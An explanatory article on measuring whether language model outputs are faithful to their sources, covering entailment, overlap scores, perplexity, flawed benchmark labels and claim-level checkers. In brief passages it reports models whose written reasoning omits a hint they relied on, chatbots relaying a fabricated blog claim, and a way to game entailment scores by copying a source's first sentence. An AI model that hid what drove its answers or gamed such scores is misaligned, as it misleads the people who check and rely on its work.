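# Measuring whether language model outputs are faithful in meaning, and whether hallucination standards could rest on such measures

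## What does it mean for an output to be faithful to its source?

People use language models to summarise reports, answer questions about documents and turn notes into letters. In each of these tasks, the output should follow a source text. An output is faithful when it asserts only what its source supports. Factuality is agreement with the facts of the world, whatever the source contains. Researchers and journalists use the word "hallucination" for both faithfulness errors, where the source does not support the content, and factuality errors, where the content is false.

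### Why nothing guarantees agreement

A model reads and produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token it knows. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, write the process as

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

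Here x is the input, including any source document, y is an output of T tokens, and y with the subscript "<t" means the tokens before token t. The probability of the whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the input and the earlier tokens.

The source appears in this formula only as part of x. It shifts the probabilities, often strongly, but no term compares the finished output with it. Training does not add such a comparison. Cossio (2025) explains in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* that next-token prediction does not explicitly aim for accuracy; an output is accurate when the probable continuation happens to be accurate. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) make the same point about faithfulness in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They studied systems that learn to summarise BBC articles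 by raising the probability of a journalist's one-sentence summary, word by word, which does not necessarily reward sticking to the article. Annotators found unsupported content in 76.9% of the journalists' summaries, mostly because these were introductory sentences that drew on outside knowledge, and a model trained on such summaries learns to add unsupported content too.

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists further causes that arise during generation. The software usually picks tokens partly at random because always taking the most likely text gives poor prose, but more randomness lets in more improbable tokens. Models also tend to give most weight to nearby words, so in a long answer the source can lose influence to the model's own recent sentences. Any wrong token becomes part of the input for every token after it. Models may still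 follow their sources well most of the time, but this is a tendency whose strength has to be measured.

### Faithful but false, true but unfaithful

In February 2026, a BBC journalist named Germain published a blog post falsely claiming a talent for eating hot dogs. Futurism reported that within 24 hours, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating the claim, while Anthropic's Claude was not. Some answers noted that the post might be a joke, until Germain added a line saying it was not satire.

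The answers that repeated the blog post were faithful to it but false. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation that keeps a public record of AI failures, classed the case as an incident in *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), because the systems had used a fabricated source and passed false information to users. No measure of faithfulness would have flagged the answers, because the fault lay in the choice of source.

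The opposite case comes from Maynez and colleagues. One of their articles reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and it never gives the year of the election. One model's summary put the election in 2016, and so did the journalist's. The year is right, yet a reader with only the article could not have known it, so the detail is true and unfaithful. (The same model also renamed the candidate "Zac Goldwin", which is neither.)

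Which of the two standards applies depends on the task, and people often don't say which one they are using. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in open-ended question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to specify its reference "world", how much of that world the model can access, and which information takes precedence in a conflict. When an evaluation measures faithfulness, the source is the whole reference world and takes precedence in every conflict.

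### Entailment, and five outputs to test it on

"Supports" usually means "entails". One text entails another when a reader who accepts the first would conclude that the second is true. *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering* (Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter definition from formal semantics, in which a sentence follows from a text if every situation that makes the text true also makes the sentence true, by virtue of meaning alone. Ordinary readers apply a looser standard because they also use background knowledge, and careful readers disagree about particular cases partly because they differ on how much of it is allowed.

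A faithful output may claim less than its source but not more, because entailment runs in one direction. "Two patients had severe side effects" entails "some patients had side effects", but the second sentence does not entail the first.

Take a short source about a drug trial (mmHg, millimetres of mercury, is the unit of blood pressure):

> The drug lowered mean blood pressure by 8 mmHg. Two patients given the drug had severe side effects. The trial did not study stroke.

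And five outputs that a model might produce from it:

- (A) "Average blood pressure fell 8 mmHg in patients given the medicine."
- (B) "The drug raised mean blood pressure by 8 mmHg."
- (C) "The drug lowered mean blood pressure by 8 mmHg and prevents strokes."
- (D) "The drug lowered mean blood pressure by 8 mmHg. High blood pressure is a risk factor for stroke."
- (E) "The drug lowered mean blood pressure by 8 mmHg."

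Output A is a faithful paraphrase. It replaces "drug", "lowered" and "mean" and restructures the sentence. If anything, it claims slightly less than the source, which says the drug caused the fall, while A only reports a fall among the patients who took it. Output B keeps eight of the nine words in the source's first sentence but reverses the finding. The pair tests whether a measure can track meaning when the unfaithful output shares more words with the source.

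Output C joins a supported claim to an unsupported one, that the drug prevents strokes. The trial did not measure strokes, so the source neither supports nor contradicts that claim. The claim is dangerous because C presents a plausible guess as a result of the trial, and readers who know that lower blood pressure generally goes with fewer strokes may believe it. It is also unclear how to score C, since half of the sentence is supported.

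Output D is harder to judge because its second sentence is a textbook fact that the source does not contain. D fails the definition of faithfulness above. It would also fail under a grading prompt included in *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people annotate faithfulness. The prompt allows paraphrase but not new information, and requires the grader to mark doubtful sentences as unfaithful. Maynez and colleagues, however, accept additions that make for a better summary, provided these are factual given the document and the relevant background knowledge. They note that researchers had reached no consensus on whether such additions are acceptable.

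Output E copies from the source word for word but leaves out the side effects. It is perfectly faithful, yet a patient who read nothing else would be badly informed. Faithfulness concerns what an output asserts, so it doesn't cover omissions, though the broader notion of "accuracy" in legal texts may cover them. The gap is also easy to exploit. Maynez and colleagues point out that a document always entails its own first sentence, so a system could earn a perfect entailment score by copying that sentence every time. They advise pairing entailment with a measure that compares the output with a reference summary.

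### Contradicting the source and adding to it

These errors are usually called "intrinsic" or "extrinsic". Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the source, as B does, and extrinsic if it adds information that a reader could not infer from the source, like the stroke claim in C or the risk factor in D. Three annotators judged each of 2,500 summaries, written by four models and the BBC's journalists for 500 articles. Depending on the model, 63% to 72% of its summaries contained extrinsic hallucinations and 17% to 20% contained intrinsic ones. When annotators then looked for evidence in Wikipedia and Google Search, over 90% of the extrinsic content proved wrong. The models are now outdated, so we can't use these rates to judge current ones, but the results suggest that a harmless addition like the one in D was the exception.

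Later surveys kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but defined them differently. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives what became the standard definition of hallucination, content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". According to *HAD* (2025), a paper on detection models, the survey counts errors as intrinsic if they contradict the source and extrinsic if they cannot be verified from it. This changes how some real errors are classified. One model in the BBC study called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues counted this as intrinsic because the model had recombined the article's own terms, but under the survey's definition it is extrinsic because the article neither confirmed it nor ruled it out.

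The old scheme then became awkward for general-purpose chatbots, which often answer without a source document. Huang and colleagues replaced its two categories with factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination. Their faithfulness category covers departing from the user's instruction (a model asked to translate a question into Spanish answers it instead), departing from the context the user provided, and self-contradiction. Only departing from the provided context concerns faithfulness to a source. Another survey, which *HAD* also describes, sorts errors by whether they conflict with the input, the context or the facts, and uses "context" to mean what the model has already written.

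*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps the older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefines the second. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the model's training data. A false statement that agrees with the training data is not a hallucination. If a model whose data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but not hallucinated. But if a user supplies a document that says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and asks where they took place according to that document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination even though it is true. Agnimo and colleagues adopt these definitions.

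Running two of the outputs through four of these definitions gives the following.

| Definition | B, which reverses the result | D, which adds a true fact |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | intrinsic | extrinsic, though factual |
| Huang and colleagues | faithfulness hallucination | unclear: no factuality error, but absent from the context |
| Agnimo and colleagues | intrinsic | intrinsic |
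| Liu and colleagues | hallucination | "unknown", so no hallucination, unless the evaluator treats the source as complete |

In the last row, Liu and colleagues count an output as a hallucination only if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world, and they label claims that the reference does not settle "unknown". Read literally, this definition also doesn't count "prevents strokes" as a hallucination, which is hard to accept in a summary of a medical trial. An evaluator can fix this by counting anything absent from the source as false, but that rule has to be stated explicitly. Cossio takes the overlapping schemes as a sign that the field is still settling its categories. Until it does, "contradicts the source" and "adds to the source" are safer terms than "intrinsic" and "extrinsic".

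### The other meaning of faithfulness

An output can also match its source by luck. Chaturvedi and colleagues gave the model XLNet a story about a kitten, Cotton, who shares a barn with other animals, and asked whether Cotton lived alone. It correctly answered "no". They then deleted the passage that supports the answer, asked again, and got "no" again. The first answer was faithful to the story as an output, but the model apparently hadn't used the passage that justified it. XLNet and two other models from before 2020, BERT and RoBERTa, failed this way in about half of the deletion tests.

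That experiment is about why a model gives an answer, which is close to a second, separate meaning of "faithful". In research on explaining AI systems, an explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction. The problem persists in current systems, which often write out their reasoning before they answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that when such models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

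*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) covers both senses of faithfulness, support from the input and an honest account of the reasoning. They require different tests. A person can check output A against the trial report by comparing the two texts. But a model's reasoning is not directly observable, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, so researchers rely on proxies that can disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg want to exclude human judgement of explanations from the test, because anyone able to judge them would already understand the model and need no explanation.

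An entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which policymakers might consult, mixes up the two senses of faithfulness. It defines faithfulness as the number of claims in an answer that the context supports, divided by the total number of claims. On the drug example, A and E score 1, B scores 0, and C and D each score one half. This formula measures faithfulness to a source. But under the heading of relevance to trustworthy AI, the same entry describes faithfulness as a measure of whether explanations reflect the true factors behind a model's outputs, and it lists tests from explanation research that are unrelated to the formula. The page carries a disclaimer that the OECD neither vets nor endorses the catalogue's entries. An auditor who used this metric to check a system's explanations would instead measure whether the context supports the claims in its answers.

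## Why do word and token scores miss changes of meaning?

The oldest automatic scores compare the words of two texts, and some newer ones use only a model's token probabilities. They take little compute, and people still use them to measure hallucination. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of hallucination research, lists BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore as common measures of faithfulness errors, and a draft ISO standard also lists such scores. The drug example shows the problem with them, because output A keeps the source's meaning in new words, while output B keeps the words and reverses the meaning.

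### Counting shared words

Exact match, the simplest score, is 1 if an output is identical to a reference, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. A reference is a text that the evaluator treats as correct, such as a model answer or a summary written by a person. With the first sentence of the drug report as the reference, output E scores 1, while A and B score 0.

BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, give partial credit for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. As Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, explain, both build on two fractions, precision and recall:

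$$P_n = \frac{\text{matching } n\text{-grams}}{n\text{-grams in the output}} \qquad R_n = \frac{\text{matching } n\text{-grams}}{n\text{-grams in the reference}}$$

BLEU uses precision. It counts each n-gram in the reference at most once, pools the counts over a whole test set, takes the geometric mean of several precisions (typically P₁ to P₄) and penalises very short outputs. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count single words and word pairs. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with or without gaps. If that sequence has L words and the two texts have m and k words, the usual score, called F1, balances precision and recall and equals 2L/(m + k).

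Output B replaces one of the source sentence's nine words, "lowered", and matches the other eight. It also matches six of the eight pairs of adjacent words, because only two pairs contain "lowered". Output A matches five of its eleven words ("blood", "pressure", "8", "mmHg" and "the") and two of its ten pairs ("blood pressure" and "8 mmHg").

| Score against the source's first sentence | A, same meaning | B, reversed meaning |
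|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Words matched (P₁) | 5/11 = 0.45 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Word pairs matched (P₂) | 2/10 = 0.20 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| BLEU, P₁ to P₄ | 0 | 0.66 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.40 | 0.89 |

A's BLEU score is zero because A shares no run of three words with the source, and a single zero wipes out the geometric mean. (Software often smooths this away when it scores single sentences.)

No pass mark on any of these scores would accept A and reject B. The scores treat all words alike, but a single word, such as "raised" or "not", can reverse a finding. METEOR, a related score, also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, which would raise A's score but not lower B's. The scores can also miss changes of meaning caused by word order. Zhang and colleagues note that when "X because Y" becomes "Y because X", BLEU drops only slightly if X and Y are long phrases, since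 nearly all the short word sequences stay the same.

### Perplexity and token entropy

Perplexity needs no reference. It measures how improbable the output's tokens were, on average, according to the model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 10 means that a typical token had a probability of about one in ten. Token entropy also takes into account the tokens that the software could have picked but didn't. If $p_v$ is the probability of token v at step t, the entropy at that step is

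$$h^{(t)} = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Researchers use both scores to detect hallucinations because they expect the probability to be more spread out when a model lacks support for what it is writing.

Token entropy measures uncertainty about wording, which is different from uncertainty about meaning. Suppose that after "The drug" a model gives "lowered" and "reduced" a probability of one half each. The entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. It would be the same for "lowered" and "raised", even though those words report opposite results. Semantic entropy, explained in a later section, is meant to fix this by grouping whole answers by meaning.

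Models can also assign a high probability to a wrong claim. A model whose training data often link blood pressure drugs to fewer strokes could give "prevents strokes" a high probability even though the report contains no findings on stroke. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) concede in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* that the entropies of a high-probability hallucination look the same as those of faithful text.

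Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight sets of questions and used a language model to label the answers. They measured each detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, perplexity scored between 0.57 and 0.78, depending on the questions. Their own score, which also uses the highest entropy in the answer, ranged from 0.57 to 0.79. Token probabilities therefore carry some information about errors, but far too little to establish that an individual answer is free of hallucination.

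### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a token. Models learn embeddings from the contexts in which tokens occur, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. BERTScore, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, replaces exact word matches with the similarity of these vectors. For a reference x and an output x̂,

$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_{j}\,(u_i \cdot v_j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{i}\,(u_i \cdot v_j) \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

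Here $u_1$ to $u_k$ are the vectors of the reference's k tokens, and $v_1$ to $v_m$ are those of the output's m tokens. All vectors have length 1, so each product is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. The software pairs every token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the cosines.

This helps with paraphrases. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", and Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to avoid such mistakes. In the drug example, BERTScore can pair "medicine" with "drug" and "average" with "mean", so A's score rises a lot.

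B's score drops very little, though. If its eight unchanged words match perfectly, B would score 8/9, or 0.89, even if "raised" and "lowered" had a similarity of zero. Their actual similarity is probably much higher, because opposites appear in the same contexts, as when drugs raise or lower blood pressure. Changing 8 mmHg to 80 or adding "not", which leaves one token without a close match, has a similarly small effect. When two things swap roles, as in "the drug outperformed the placebo" and "the placebo outperformed the drug", every word in one sentence has an identical word to match in the other.

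BERTScore has some protection against these errors because a token's vector depends on its neighbours, so a swap or a negation also shifts the vectors of other words. Zhang and colleagues found BERTScore more robust than earlier scores on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. However, the shifts in the vectors are small compared with everything that stays the same.

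Better embeddings also can't fix the symmetry of F. Swapping the two texts exchanges P and R but leaves F unchanged, whereas entailment runs in one direction. So F is the same whether the output drops a detail or adds it.

### Agreement with human readers

Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark unsupported content in summaries of BBC articles, and used Spearman's correlation to measure how well automatic scores agreed with the annotators. This correlation is 1 when two measures rank the summaries in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. It was 0.197 for ROUGE-1, 0.162 for both ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and 0.190 for BERTScore. It was 0.431 for an entailment model, which estimated whether the article entailed the summary, even though the model was trained on pairs of single sentences.

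ROUGE and BERTScore missed changes of meaning partly because they compared each summary with the journalist's summary and never with the article. Most of the journalists' summaries contained unsupported details, so a model could score higher by adding the same ones, such as the year 2016 in the story about Zac Goldsmith. One summary of that story described a "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" as already elected mayor and got a ROUGE-1 score of 45.7 out of 100. A summary that correctly described Zac Goldsmith as chosen to stand, and was wrong only in calling him a former candidate, scored only slightly higher, at 50.0.

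The scores weren't much better at comparing whole systems. The system with the highest ROUGE-1 was also the most faithful, but ROUGE-1 ranked the other three in the reverse order of their faithfulness (though the differences between those three ROUGE scores weren't significant). Maynez and colleagues then used the entailment model to choose among the four systems' summaries for each article. Compared with always using the best system, this raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% to 31.5% but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9, so a developer relying only on ROUGE would have rejected the improvement.

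These systems are old, but later comparisons found similar results. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* cites studies of several other tasks in which traditional scores correlated poorly with human judgments of hallucination. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six families of hallucination measures on the outputs of 37 language models. The measures often disagreed with human judgments, and grading by a language model, especially GPT-4, gave the best results overall.

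### What happens when ROUGE supplies the labels

Overlap scores have also distorted research on other ways of detecting hallucinations. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and many have counted an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score against a reference answer is below 0.3. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, examined how this affects the results. They had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer about 11,600 questions from three datasets. The models had no source document, so the study is about factuality, but the problem with the labels would be the same for faithfulness. The team labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE and once with GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge, and scored the same detectors against both sets of labels.

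The preprint of *The Illusion of Progress* gives examples of ROUGE's mistakes. One question was when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer was "1813". A model replied with a correct twelve-word sentence that named Jane Austen and ended in "1813". Only one of the twelve words matches the reference, so the answer scores 2/13, or 0.15, and counts as a hallucination. Any answer of six or more words fails against a one-word reference. But "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the correct "24 episodes" and passes.

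Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers. Of the answers that ROUGE labelled as hallucinations, they agreed with only 40%, compared with 74% for the LLM judge. Both methods caught 96% of the real errors. These figures probably exaggerate ROUGE's weakness, because the team deliberately picked cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed. (The sample can't have consisted only of such cases, or the two methods could not both have caught nearly all the errors.)

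The choice of labels mattered a lot for Mistral and less for Llama. The table gives average AUROC over the three datasets. The Eigenscore detector compares a model's internal states across repeated answers, and the method in the last row simply treats longer answers as more suspicious.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
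| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

The paper's headline drop of "up to 45.9%" is for perplexity on Mistral's answers to one dataset, NQ-Open, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper gets this percentage by dividing the difference by the lower number; relative to the starting value, the drop is 31%. It is also the largest drop among the published detectors, and perplexity on Llama's answers did slightly better with the judge's labels.

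Length explains much of this. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the 0.3 cut-off, whether or not they were right. On NQ-Open, ROUGE accepted 7.8% of Mistral's answers, while the judge accepted 39.0%. ROUGE therefore labelled answers as hallucinated largely because they were long, and answer length alone beat every published detector in the study when scored against those labels. Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information but raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964. Accuracy did fall from 70% to 60% when they prompted for long answers instead of concise ones, so length is a modest signal of error, but ROUGE made it look like an excellent one.

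Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found that popular test sets were built in a way that let a simple text-similarity score, with no access to the model's internals, detect their hallucinations almost perfectly. When they compared 22 detectors without this shortcut, most of the established ones performed near chance. The consistent exceptions were two classifiers trained on models' internal states, one of which was their own. So a high published AUROC means little unless we know where the labels and wrong answers came from.

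### Detectors that mark individual tokens

Some recent detectors are called "token-level", usually because they mark which tokens contain an error. Unlike the scores above, they can learn to do this from judgments about meaning. In the drug example, such a detector would mark "raised" in B, "prevents strokes" in C, and nothing in A.

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to mathematics with a system called TokenHD. Four language models read solutions to maths problems and picked out the wrong passages. The researchers converted these selections into a score for every token, giving more weight to the more reliable models, and trained small detectors to predict the scores. TokenHD looks for faulty reasoning and doesn't compare an output with a source, but the same method could be trained on judgments about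 what a source supports.

The detectors were tested on new solutions in which two strong OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3, had marked the errors. The smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored an F1 of 64 out of 100 at finding the marked tokens on one standard set of problems. The same model had scored 10 before this training, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about fifty times its size, scored 55. However, the small detector wrongly marked about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions, compared with 0.2% for QwQ-32B.

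Some methods do rely on token probabilities alone. In *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals*, Kumar (2025) has a model answer the same prompt three times and flags each position where the token's log-probability varies by more than a fixed amount. Paraphrase is a problem here too, because if one answer begins "The drug lowered" and another "Average blood pressure fell", the method compares unrelated words at each position, and the variance doesn't indicate whether the facts differ. Kumar reports that the method flagged 72% of the tokens from a very small model and 27% from Mistral 7B, but doesn't test the flags against human judgments, so these percentages aren't hallucination rates.

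### Where overlap scores remain useful

Overlap scores work much better for comparing translation systems than for checking a single sentence. Zhang and colleagues report that BLEU's correlation with human ratings of whole systems was above 0.94 in 12 of 14 translation directions, and 0.66 and 0.83 in the two that involved Turkish. Averaging over many sentences evens out chance differences in wording, and a better translation system will usually share more phrases with a good human translation. But the average reflects general quality, so a rare but dangerous reversal of meaning would barely change it.

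Word and token scores are also more reliable when answers are short and have a fixed format. When Janiak and colleagues first gave Llama five examples of brief answers, ROUGE's AUROC for predicting the judge's labels rose from 0.88 to 0.92. ROUGE beat BERTScore for both models, with and without the examples, so the more sophisticated score isn't always the safer choice. In summarisation, ROUGE can be the reference-based check that Maynez and colleagues want alongside an entailment score.

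Overlap with the source itself, rather than with a reference, can help a reviewer decide what to check first. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, collected human judgments of 10,200 summaries that copied from their sources to different degrees. Summaries that copied less generally had more errors, though how many more depended on factors such as the system's training data. *FEQA* (2020), which introduced a faithfulness measure based on question answering, found the same tendency. A heavily reworded summary therefore deserves a closer look, but B shows that a reviewer can't skip the ones that copy. For text in quotation marks, exact match against the source is the right test, because any change to a quotation is an error even when the meaning stays the same.

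## How can each claim in an output be checked against its source?

Output B fools the word-overlap scores because they give "raised" no more weight than "the". Most current measures of faithfulness work on claims instead of words, in four steps:

1. Split the output into atomic claims, short statements that carry one piece of information each, and word every claim so that it makes sense on its own.
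2. Find the passages in the source that bear on each claim.
3. Decide whether those passages support the claim.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score, or into a pass or fail.

The basic score, which is in the OECD's catalogue, is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. Es, James and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Ragas* for systems that retrieve documents and answer questions from them.

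Researchers built the best-known tools for these steps between 2020 and 2024, mostly from small models that each did one job. A large language model now often does both splitting and judging, as in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). Small trained checkers are still used because they cost far less to run.

### Splitting the output

Es and colleagues use a short prompt to have a language model create one or more statements from each sentence of an answer. For output C, a good result would be "The drug lowered mean blood pressure by 8 mmHg" and "The drug prevents strokes". The original sentence names the drug only once, so it must be named again in the second statement. Researchers call this rewording decontextualisation. It matters most for sentences that depend on earlier ones, such as "It also prevents strokes".

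No rule determines how finely to split an output into claims, and the choice affects the score. B scores 0 if it is treated as a single claim. But a splitter could also divide it into "The drug raised mean blood pressure" and "The drug changed mean blood pressure by 8 mmHg". The report supports only the second claim, so B would score 1/2, the same as C.

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) reports the same effect on real text. Several splitting methods applied to the same biographies produced different numbers of claims and different scores, and a higher score didn't mean a better split. The paper recommends discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support, because the splitter introduced the error. This doesn't settle how fine the split should be. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) says that work in this area always leaves the procedure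 underspecified, and that fixed rules may work poorly when some sentences contain many facts and others only one. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without the splitting prompt used to produce it.

Splitting an output into large pieces lets errors through. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found multi-part statements that had been left whole and accepted even though the evidence supported only some of their parts. Smaller pieces avoid this problem but lose the connections between claims. For example, a model might write, "Because the drug lowered blood pressure, two patients had severe side effects." If the trial report supports both the drop in blood pressure and the side effects, checking them separately gives the sentence a score of 1, even though the model invented the causal link. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests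 a possible remedy, a second check in which the verifier sees each small fact together with the full claim it came from.

Splitting sentences into separate facts may not improve the verdicts much. *MiniCheck* (2024) compares eight checkers with and without splitting, counting a sentence as supported only if all its facts are. GPT-4's average accuracy rose by 0.3 points with splitting, and the changes for seven smaller checkers ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeats the comparison with ten checkers, most of them newer, and finds changes between −0.2 and +0.5 points. A sentence typically contains two to four facts, so splitting takes about two to four times as much computation. Its main advantage is that it shows a reader which part of a sentence is wrong.

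### Finding the relevant passages

For a source as short as the trial report, this step is trivial, because the whole text fits into the checker. Long documents and collections have to be searched. If the search misses the supporting passage, a faithful claim fails. If it finds that passage but misses a later qualification, an unfaithful claim can pass.

*MiniCheck* gives a good example of the second error. In an interview, one speaker says that airlines will describe weather and labour problems as beyond their control. The other replies that both are within their control, then adds, "Weather, I understand." According to a model's summary, experts disagree with the airlines about both. A checker given only the start of the reply would accept this claim, although the speaker goes on to concede the point about weather.

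Splitting a claim into sub-claims makes the search for evidence matter more, because each sub-claim needs its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested this on fact-checking datasets. On one of them, splitting raised balanced accuracy by about 5 points when each sub-claim came with its own matching evidence, but gave no gain when all sub-claims shared the evidence collected for the original claim. On another dataset, adding noisy sub-claims without matching evidence lowered balanced accuracy by about 5 points.

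Most systems search for the source of a claim by similarity of meaning, using embeddings. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, instead trace which parts of the input the model drew on as it wrote. Their method works backwards through the network's calculations and scores how much each earlier passage contributed to each fragment of the answer. It then gives the fragment and its most influential passages to a small checker. Hallucinated fragments tend to depend more on the model's own earlier sentences and less on the source. The method needs access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor of a closed system couldn't use it.

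The pipeline in *Conformal Factuality Control* lets the search stand in for the verdict. It gathers documents over several rounds of retrieval and gives each claim c the score

$$R(c) = \max_{d \in D}\,[\mathrm{sim}(x,d)\cdot \mathrm{sim}(c,d)]_{+}$$

where x is the question, D is the set of documents and "sim" is similarity. (The plus sign means that negative values count as zero.) A claim scores highly if some document resembles both it and the question. A language model labels the claims in a set of practice answers, the researchers use those labels to set a cut-off, and the system can then filter new answers without any further labelling. This is cheap, but resemblance isn't support. "The drug raised mean blood pressure" probably resembles the trial report about as much as the true statement does, so a filter of this kind should be better at removing claims from nowhere than at catching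 reversals.

### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Early attempts to check summaries this way did little better than guessing. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to text length. The models were trained on pairs of single sentences, and they failed when the first text was a whole document. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the third sentence.

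SummaC compares every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary. The same example has four document sentences and three summary sentences, which gives twelve entailment probabilities:

| | Document sentence 1 | Document sentence 2 | Document sentence 3 | Document sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Summary sentence 2 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
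| Summary sentence 3 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler version of SummaC keeps the highest number in each row, which is the strongest support from any single document sentence. The three values are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the third summary sentence stands out as unsupported. The summary's score is the mean, 0.67, but it would be 0.985 without that sentence. Because one outlier can determine a row's score, a second version sorts all the values in the row into 50 bins and uses learned weights to turn the bin counts into a score.

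Taking the best single sentence can give the wrong result when a conclusion depends on two. Suppose the trial report also said that 50 patients took the drug. "Severe side effects occurred in 4% of patients given the drug" would then be faithful, since two out of 50 is 4%. But neither sentence entails it alone, so SummaC would probably mark it as unsupported. Splitting the claim wouldn't help, because it is already atomic.

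AlignScore, from 2023, eases this by using larger blocks of text. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens, scores each output sentence against every chunk, keeps the best score for each sentence and averages those scores. Its model was trained on seven kinds of task, including entailment, paraphrase and question answering. Hu and colleagues retrained AlignScore as the small checker in their 2026 method.

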